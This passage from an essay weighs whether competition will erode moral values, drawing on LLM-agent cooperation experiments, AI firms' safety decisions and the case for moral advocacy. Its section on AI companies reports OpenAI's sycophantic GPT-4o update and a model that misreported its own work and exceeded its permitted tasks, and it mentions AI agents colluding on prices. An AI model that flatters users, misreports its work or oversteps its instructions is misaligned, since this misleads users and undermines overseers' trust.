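Later studies used newer models and more runs. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Four models wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In populations of 12, attitudes with higher payoffs spread until one had taken over.

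When the population started evenly split among three attitudes, aggression won 2 to 27 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the third expected by chance. In the harshest test, eight of the 12 agents started as aggressive and one move in ten was accidentally reversed. Aggression then won 52 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance. It did worse than chance for nine of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, so it usually won because it started with a majority.

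Cooperation's advantage may shrink as agents improve. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the average payoff of the aggressive strategies rose from 61 to 91 per cent of the average for cooperative ones. As the gap closes, luck and the starting proportions of aggressive and cooperative strategies matter more.

Models' behavior also varies by developer. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the same game, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. As Zúñiga Bolívar reports, they also found that Google's models were more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative.

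Two players who meet repeatedly can punish each other directly, which is much harder in an anonymous crowd. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models and told it to write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. The researchers ran each of three games 100 times with groups of four and 100 times with groups of 64.

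| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0 per cent, the worst total the group could get, to 100 per cent, the best.

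The payoffs explain much of the difference. In the shared-fund game, each unit a player pays in is doubled and split equally among the group. For each unit, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that the size of the whole population also matters. Their groups always had six players with 40 units each. Each group had to raise 120 units over ten rounds, or its players risked losing everything they had kept. The researchers ran 3,950 games with five commercial models and used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners.

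In a population of six, selection favoured Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. When the risk of disaster was 90 per cent, groups selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for randomly chosen groups. In a population of 30, sorted at random into groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its fair share.

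When the whole population is six players, an agent can succeed just by doing better than the other five, even if its stinginess ruins the whole group. In a larger population, it also competes with members of more successful groups. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others in which prompts became selfish under selection among individuals but stayed cooperative under selection among groups.

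| Study | What agents inherited | What counted as success | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt | Staying solvent | Accuracy, only where mistakes cost money |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' strategies, as advice | Finishing in the richer half | Generosity, in three of five Claude runs |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | Payoff against other agents | Usually cooperation, less often after a bad start |
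| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and attitude | Earning more than another user | Some public spirit in small groups, little in large ones |
| Huynh and colleagues | A choice of model, in a calculation | Expected payoff | Fair sharing, in larger populations at moderate or high risk |

### Behaviour and final values

The researchers chose the payoffs in all of these experiments, and changing a fine or the size of a group was enough to reverse the result. The experiments therefore show that selection can quickly change a population of AI agents, but not which traits a real economy would favour. Runs of ten generations or 25 rounds are also too short to reveal a disadvantage of 1 per cent. The study by Willis and colleagues ran for 2,000 generations, but these only changed the proportions of strategies that the models had written beforehand.

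The agents' behaviour may also reveal little about what they value. Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk of disaster, where contributing only wasted money, but four of the five models contributed anyway. When the researchers added a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered, the average contribution of Claude Haiku 4.5 in these games fell from 18 units to 0.3. Without that test, an observer could easily have mistaken its contributions for a commitment to fairness. Several models could say which choice paid better but went on playing as before.

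None of the games had a later stage in which the winners could use what they had gained. Christiano's patient altruist would have played exactly like an egoist in most of them, so the experiments don't show whether altruists would catch up by postponing their good deeds. They also mostly tested cooperation between agents that could reward or punish one another. Vallinder and Hughes warn that such cooperation can hurt outsiders, for instance if agents representing rival firms collude on prices. None of the games required agents to care about an animal or a digital mind that could do nothing in return.

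### Pressure on AI companies

AI companies compete for customers and investors, and a change in Anthropic's safety policy suggests that this has affected their conduct. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

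Bostrom had suggested that rulers might abandon an expensive policy before any rival overtook them, and Anthropic's decision looks similar. But someone who cared only about safety could defend the decision, because a pause by one careful company might give the lead to a less careful one. The change shows that competition can stop a company from making a promise that would put it at a disadvantage, but not that its leaders had come to care less about safety.

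The second episode resembles El and Zou's experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it.

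OpenAI blamed its training and testing rather than its rivals. But AI companies compete in large part for users' approval, and here that approval pushed a product towards telling people what they wanted to hear. The company began withdrawing the update within three days, after public complaints. People noticed the flattery because it was blatant, and subtler flattery that users enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

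### Restraint since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

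Evaluators may slow a company down if they find problems, but letting them in does not commit the company to any particular pace. Steps that would directly limit the race require rivals to act together. Amodei's essay came seven months after his company dropped its promise to pause. Both are consistent with wanting a slower race but being unwilling to slow down alone. If so, competition changed the company's actions but not its concern about the pace, and that concern could influence events again once an agreement seemed possible.

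OpenAI made a more concrete sacrifice later that month when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that there was a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

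Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than a general slowdown would have. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, Gangwar (2026) described the company as releasing models at "breakneck speed". It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the announcement, so customers already had new products to use.

Customers also have their own reasons to avoid an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication fits this case well, since OpenAI rejected a model partly for being disobedient. The comparison is less helpful for predicting whether a company would hold back an obedient model that harmed other people.

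Shelving one model is also a one-off loss. If a company that doubles its revenue every year loses a month of growth, it falls about 6 per cent behind an otherwise equal rival and stays about 6 per cent behind. A promise to release only models that meet a standard rivals ignore could slow the company's growth every year, and that loss would compound.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and one executive's decision can change the behaviour of a large part of the industry. With so few competitors, nobody can yet separate the effects of selection from the choices of particular people. The September commitments were less than a month old in early October 2026, so it was too early to tell whether a company would keep them while losing customers to a rival.

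## Whether early moral advocacy would still matter

Under steady selection, a value's long-run share depends on its fitness and on how often people adopt or abandon it, but not on its starting share. If a wide moral circle has a fitness disadvantage of 1 per cent a year, even winning over almost everybody would delay its decline by only several centuries. Someone who accepts this can still campaign for animals to help those alive now, but not on the grounds that the campaign might also help beings over millions of years. That possibility made advocacy look better than most other good causes.

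People who doubt that anyone can influence far-future values often conclude that preventing human extinction matters more than advocacy, but the same reasoning weakens the case for that too. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no species on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50 per cent. On those figures, preventing extinction determines whether the region is settled at all only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise it affects who lives there. If competition gives every civilisation the same values in the end, it hardly matters who that is, or whether humans or competing AI systems are in charge. Someone convinced that selection will decide everything therefore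 has most reason to work on limiting competition, or on problems in the present.

### The debate over spreading values

Tomasik set out a case for advocacy in April 2013. Most people already want to prevent extinction, for their own sake and their children's, so he expected governments to spend heavily on it. Few people promote unusual values, such as the wish to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. Suppose that *P* is the chance that humans colonise space, and that *U* of the *N* people competing to shape the result hold the unusual value. To someone who thinks other futures are almost worthless, the expected value of the future is roughly:

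*P* × *U* / *N*

Raising either *P* or *U* by 1 per cent of its current value is then worth the same amount. Tomasik thought an organisation spending millions of dollars would be lucky to raise *P* by 0.1 per cent, but might raise *U* by 1, 5 or even 10 per cent, because *U* starts so small.

The fraction *U*/*N* has to describe the far future rather than today, and Tomasik conceded that competition or random change would very likely erase his values by then. He relied on the remaining chance that a singleton would preserve its goals, or that distant regions of space could each keep their own. Selection does little to weaken his comparison between advocacy and preventing extinction, because it makes both less valuable. If competition eliminates a value, colonising space is worth almost nothing to the people who held it. Selection matters more to someone who thinks, as Hanson does, that the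 winners would have lives worth living. That person would think preventing extinction still did good if competition shaped the future, but that advocacy did not.

Two months later, in *Against moral advocacy* (2013), Christiano rejected the whole approach. He thought it far-fetched that anyone could change long-term values on purpose, but his main objection was that success would not be particularly desirable. Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) summarises the reasoning as a claim that spreading values is often zero-sum, because when one group campaigns, others campaign for something else, and they end up roughly where they started. Tomasik later found the case for compromise more persuasive, and disowned his essay insofar as it encouraged people to push their own values at the expense of deals that would benefit everyone.

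Christiano's objection and the argument from selection apply in different circumstances, so a sceptic can't simply combine them. If early gains last, rival campaigners have a lot to compete for, and a truce could save them all money. They have little to compete for if selection erases those gains.

Baumann replied that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. He also thought that people who disagree with animal advocates seldom organise to fight for the opposite view. That second claim looks less certain now that Italy and Florida have banned cultivated meat, which is grown from cells without slaughtering animals. But even a fierce dispute over animals would leave room for compromise, because livestock farmers want an income rather than suffering for its own sake.

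Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the think tank Sentience Institute, published a longer case for advocacy in February 2018. He tentatively favoured expanding the moral circle over AI alignment research, which aims to make AI do what its designers intend. An obedient AI could still serve people who ignored animals and digital minds. Anthis put the chance that the moral circle would fail to reach all sentient beings at somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent, and called this an intuitive estimate he was not prepared to justify. He recognised that moral gains could disappear unless something fixed society's values, but thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had a significant chance of doing so. He was unsure how far evolutionary pressure would shape future beings. His argument for urgency therefore depended on values being locked in, and it weakens as the chance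 of continued selection rises.

One commenter objected that a wide moral circle among AI designers might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. Designers who cared nothing for animals might build an AI that learned better values than theirs, while compassionate designers might still fail because of an arms race or a technical mistake. He suggested that advocates who expect AI to settle the future should try to persuade the people building it rather than the general public. Baumann had made a similar recommendation, to shape the values of the people who shape technology. This is a sensible response to soft path dependence, but if selection continues after the designers have finished, their values are only another starting point.

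Others disagree about whether advocacy is needed. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that future agents will probably value the same things people value today. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), however, argues that people now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any goal, and that they may disagree more once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims. It adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their current agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

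Advocacy therefore matters most when neither reflection nor competition settles which values prevail. Advocates could only speed up agreement if everyone would reach the right view by thinking about it, and could only delay the outcome if the fittest view always won.

### Keeping an early gain

An advocate's gains could survive if competition ended soon enough. If a world government stopped competition after 500 years, and a wide moral circle had a fitness cost of 0.1 per cent a year, its share would fall from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. Advocates who had doubled the starting odds would have raised the final share to 12 per cent, and could keep it. With a fitness cost of 1 per cent a year, the final share would be below 0.2 per cent with or without them. For the gains to survive, competition would therefore have to end within a few multiples of 1/*s* years, where *s* is the annual fitness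 cost. That is a few centuries when *s* is 1 per cent.

Baumann points out that advocates may not need their values to last even that long if people who hold them are present when someone makes a decisive choice, for example about the design of advanced AI. The choice would still have its effects even if the overall distribution of values later returned to where it was. But the choice itself would have to withstand competition, which a worldwide limit on growth might do and a single company's policy would not.

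The main difficulty is that competition may already have changed the values of whoever ends it. Assadi also credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A settlement on Earth would protect a value only until such a meeting.

Early gains would also last if the value did not put its holders at a competitive disadvantage and people did not abandon it for other reasons. People who want to build good lives can wait until the race for resources is over. Refusing to exploit animals or digital minds is harder to postpone, but technology can make the disadvantage small. If cultivated meat became cheaper and tastier than chicken, people who refused to eat chicken would give up nothing. Advocates who fund such substitutes may therefore protect the value better than those who only persuade people to hold it.

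But a value that is not a competitive disadvantage today may become one. Forethought considers the possibility that liberal and egalitarian views spread because societies that held them did better economically. That advantage might disappear after AGI, when human labour would no longer have economic value. The constraints on Carlsmith's list, such as honesty and the protection of dependants, could also become disadvantages if rivals found ways to profit from ignoring them. Advocates therefore can't treat a value's present success as proof that it has no competitive disadvantage.

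Early advocacy could also matter when a value does better the more common it is, because an early campaign can then determine which value wins. Some evidence suggests that moral concern reinforces itself. Anthis and Paez (2021) report in *Moral circle expansion* that concern for members of some outlying groups makes concern for others easier. Forethought describes how pressure to conform can change beliefs as well as behaviour. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president announced a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Neither finding shows that a wide moral circle becomes competitive once enough people share it.

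Uncertainty about a threshold can raise the expected value of advocacy. Suppose a value takes over completely if its starting share is above the threshold and disappears if it is below, and an advocate thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. A value that starts with 10 per cent then has a 10 per cent chance of taking over. Raising its starting share to 11 per cent adds one percentage point to its expected final share, the same gain as under hard freezing, although there is a 99 per cent chance that the extra point changes nothing.

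With better information about the threshold, an advocate might find the same campaign worthless or very valuable. If they learned that it was between 40 and 60 per cent, moving from 10 to 11 per cent would achieve nothing, while moving from 45 to 46 would add five points to the expected final share. Rival campaigners could make the same calculation, so Christiano's worry about zero-sum advocacy is most serious near a threshold.

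### Changing what competition rewards

Advocates can also try to make ill-treatment unprofitable. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 10 on sales of 100 if it treats its digital workers well, and 13 if it treats them badly. If countries that buy 40 per cent of its output refuse to trade with any firm that ill-treats its workers, ill-treatment would reduce its sales to 60 and its profit to 7.8, making decent treatment the more competitive policy. The boycott would work if it covered more than about 23 per cent of the market.

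A boycott's effect depends on how its rule is worded. If it covers only goods made by ill-treated workers, the firm can treat the workers who supply the boycotting countries well and the rest badly. It would then make a profit of 11.8, more than it makes by treating them all well. Most of its workers would get nothing from the campaign. Advocates would need rules that covered everything a firm did, and inspectors to check compliance.

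A boycott also raises prices for the countries that impose it. If the higher prices slow their growth, their share of the market shrinks until ill-treatment is profitable again. Britain gave up its duties against slave-grown sugar under economic pressure. Such measures can therefore last only if their supporters keep enough of the world's trade, or if the penalty is so heavy that few countries choose to trade with offenders.

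A rule that covered every major power would avoid this problem, so advocates might do more by helping to build coordination than by changing opinions directly. Enough powers would have to join and be able to verify one another's conduct, and the resulting institutions would have to protect the beings the advocates care about. Bostrom's singleton is a demanding version of the same idea.

Hanson warns on Overcoming Bias that regulating competition may settle values faster than competition itself would. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. If he is right, limiting competition would also be a way to lock in whatever people currently believe.

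If Hanson is right, coordination would make early advocacy more important. A central power that settled values quickly would base them on what its founders and officials believed, so changing those beliefs beforehand could have very long-lasting effects. But everyone else's campaigns would matter more too. A world government whose founders cared only about humans might entrench the neglect of digital minds more firmly than competing states would have, since one of those states might have tried something better. Advocates who help build a world government without winning the argument about its values could leave the beings they care about worse off.

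Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open. For example, states could sign a 50-year treaty limiting competition, with an option to renew it. This would reduce the danger that Hanson describes, but selection would start again if the treaty lapsed. Assadi cautions that attempts to prevent value erosion may fail or create serious risks of their own.

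### Beings that hold no competing power

Most arguments about competition concern agents that can expand, trade and fight. Farmed animals can do none of these things, and digital minds might not be able to either if others owned them. Forethought notes that oppressed groups have won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and organising, which chickens cannot do. By 2025, farmers were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Digital minds could be even easier to ignore, because designers might create them never to complain, or even to enjoy servitude that was still bad for them.

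How such beings are treated therefore depends on whether powerful agents care about them and on which treatment uses the fewest resources. Competition may eliminate concern that uses up resources, but the most efficient treatment need not always be cruel. Anthis, in his Sentience Institute post, thought farmed animals unlikely to be necessary in the far future, since they are an inefficient way to produce food. If something more efficient replaced them, factory farming could end even if nobody's moral circle had widened. Competition would also discourage cruelty that brings no return. Anthis feared that powerful beings might use weaker minds for revenge or sadism, but an owner who spent resources on either would grow more slowly, just as one who spent them on animal shelters would.

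Anthis also mentioned suffering that could be useful to those who cause it, through labour, experiments and threats to harm beings that a rival cares about. Judging by the history of evolution on Earth, he thought that punishment might motivate workers more strongly than reward, but he was unsure whether this would be true of digital minds or was an accident of biology. If fear and enjoyment motivated equally well, owners would have no competitive reason to prefer either, and even slight concern for the workers could lead them to choose enjoyment.

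Welfare can be a by-product of productivity, but only when providing it raises total output. If a digital worker needs to rest for 10 per cent of its running time to stay content, resting raises total output only if it increases output per working hour by more than about 11 per cent. That might be true of work that takes concentration, long experience or initiative. It is less likely if an owner can run a copy for an hour, delete it and start again from a rested original. Such copies might suffer little, because they never get tired, but the owner would have no commercial reason to care how they felt except where it affected that hour's work.

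Even when contented workers produce more, owners may not choose to keep them contented. Suppose a barn costs 1,000 a year to run. With 1,000 hens, each bringing in 2 after the cost of feed, the farmer makes a profit of 1,000. With 2,000 hens, crowding and disease reduce this to 1.50 each, but the profit rises to 2,000. Each hen is less productive and worse off, but the farmer earns more because the barn was the scarce resource. For digital minds, the scarce resource would probably be computing power. Competition would then favour whatever produced the most per unit of computing power, which might be a contented mind, a frightened one or a program that felt nothing.

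A small minority could still make a large difference if decent treatment were cheap. Baumann points out that basic welfare laws, such as those requiring farmers to stun animals before slaughter, prevent much of the suffering that would otherwise occur, even though most people care fairly little about farmed animals. Suppose a minority with 0.9 per cent of the world's income wants every digital worker to be treated decently, and this would cost owners 0.1 per cent of world income. The minority could pay the full cost with a ninth of its income. If decent treatment cost 5 per cent of world income, the minority's entire income would cover less than a fifth of it. Such payments would also slow the minority's growth, and some owners might create suffering minds in order to be paid to stop.

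Digital minds could also acquire power of their own. Forethought proposes AI rights as one way to steer the future. If the law let digital minds own property, refuse work or sue, they could defend their interests without relying on anyone's sympathy. Competition would then favour the digital minds that used their rights well. Such rights might be one of the more durable things early advocates could achieve, provided that owners could not design minds that would sign them away. Advocates for animals have no equivalent, because animals such as chickens will always need human or AI guardians.

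### An illustrative comparison with work on coordination

A worked example can combine these considerations, although all its figures are invented. Suppose that early advocacy keeps 100 per cent of its effect under hard freezing, 30 per cent under soft path dependence and 2 per cent under competitive selection. The 2 per cent allows for the chance that competition ends early, that a threshold is close, or that one of the other routes works. If selection does not happen, hard freezing and soft path dependence have odds of 3 to 4. Advocacy would then keep an average of (3 × 100% + 4 × 30%) / 7, or 60 per cent of its effect. If selection has a chance *q*, the expected effect is:

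(1 − *q*) × 0.60 + *q* × 0.02

This gives 0.60 if selection is impossible, 0.43 if it has a 30 per cent chance and 0.08 if it has a 90 per cent chance. So a 30 per cent chance of selection removes less than a third of the case for early advocacy, while a 90 per cent chance removes nearly seven-eighths. Advocacy is still worth something in either case, but people who want to do the most good also need to know what else the money could do.

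Suppose that a given sum could go either to advocacy, which would raise the starting share of a wide moral circle by one percentage point, or to coordination, which would reduce the chance of selection by one percentage point. Suppose also that the wide moral circle would eventually govern 20 per cent of the world's resources without selection and almost none with it. Coordination would then add about 0.20 points to its expected final share, which is 1 per cent of 20 points. Advocacy would add 0.43 points if the chance of selection were 30 per cent and 0.08 if it were 90 per cent. The two would add the same amount if the chance were about 69 per cent.

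The ranking also depends on assumptions other than the chance of selection. The table shows the expected gain, in percentage points, when each of these is changed on its own.

| Assumptions | Advocacy, 30% chance of selection | Advocacy, 90% chance of selection | Coordination, either chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| A wide moral circle would govern 50% without selection | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
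| The money reduces the chance of selection by only a quarter of a point | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Half of the futures that coordination saves exclude the wide moral circle | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Coordination becomes more valuable as the advocated value becomes more popular, because there is more to protect. Someone who expects people to widen their moral circles anyway should therefore lean towards coordination. The gain from coordination halves in the last row, which represents Hanson's fear that the body that ends competition will lock in the wrong values.

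The comparison also depends on how much of advocacy's effect survives selection. If the routes described above were more promising and advocacy kept 20 per cent of its effect under selection instead of 2 per cent, its expected effect at a 90 per cent chance of selection would be 0.24 rather than 0.08. Coordination would also gain less than 0.20 points, because competition would destroy less without it. Even someone almost certain that competition will continue would then expect more from advocacy than from coordination.

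The table treats coordination as equally easy whatever the chance of selection, which is probably wrong. If someone thinks selection is 90 per cent likely because they expect treaties to fail, their money would do little to prevent it. If they think it is 90 per cent likely only because hardly anyone has tried to limit competition yet, funding coordination looks much better.

Coordination and moral advocacy also help each other. If coordination reduced the chance of selection from 90 to 80 per cent, the expected effect of advocacy would rise from 0.08 to 0.14. Unchecked competition could destroy what many people with different values care about, so they all have reason to support that reduction. Christiano's zero-sum objection therefore has little force against it. This broad support may also mean that governments and companies fund coordination without much help from moral advocates. By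 Tomasik's reasoning, one more supporter would then make a larger difference in a cause that few powerful people have a selfish reason to take up, such as the treatment of digital minds.
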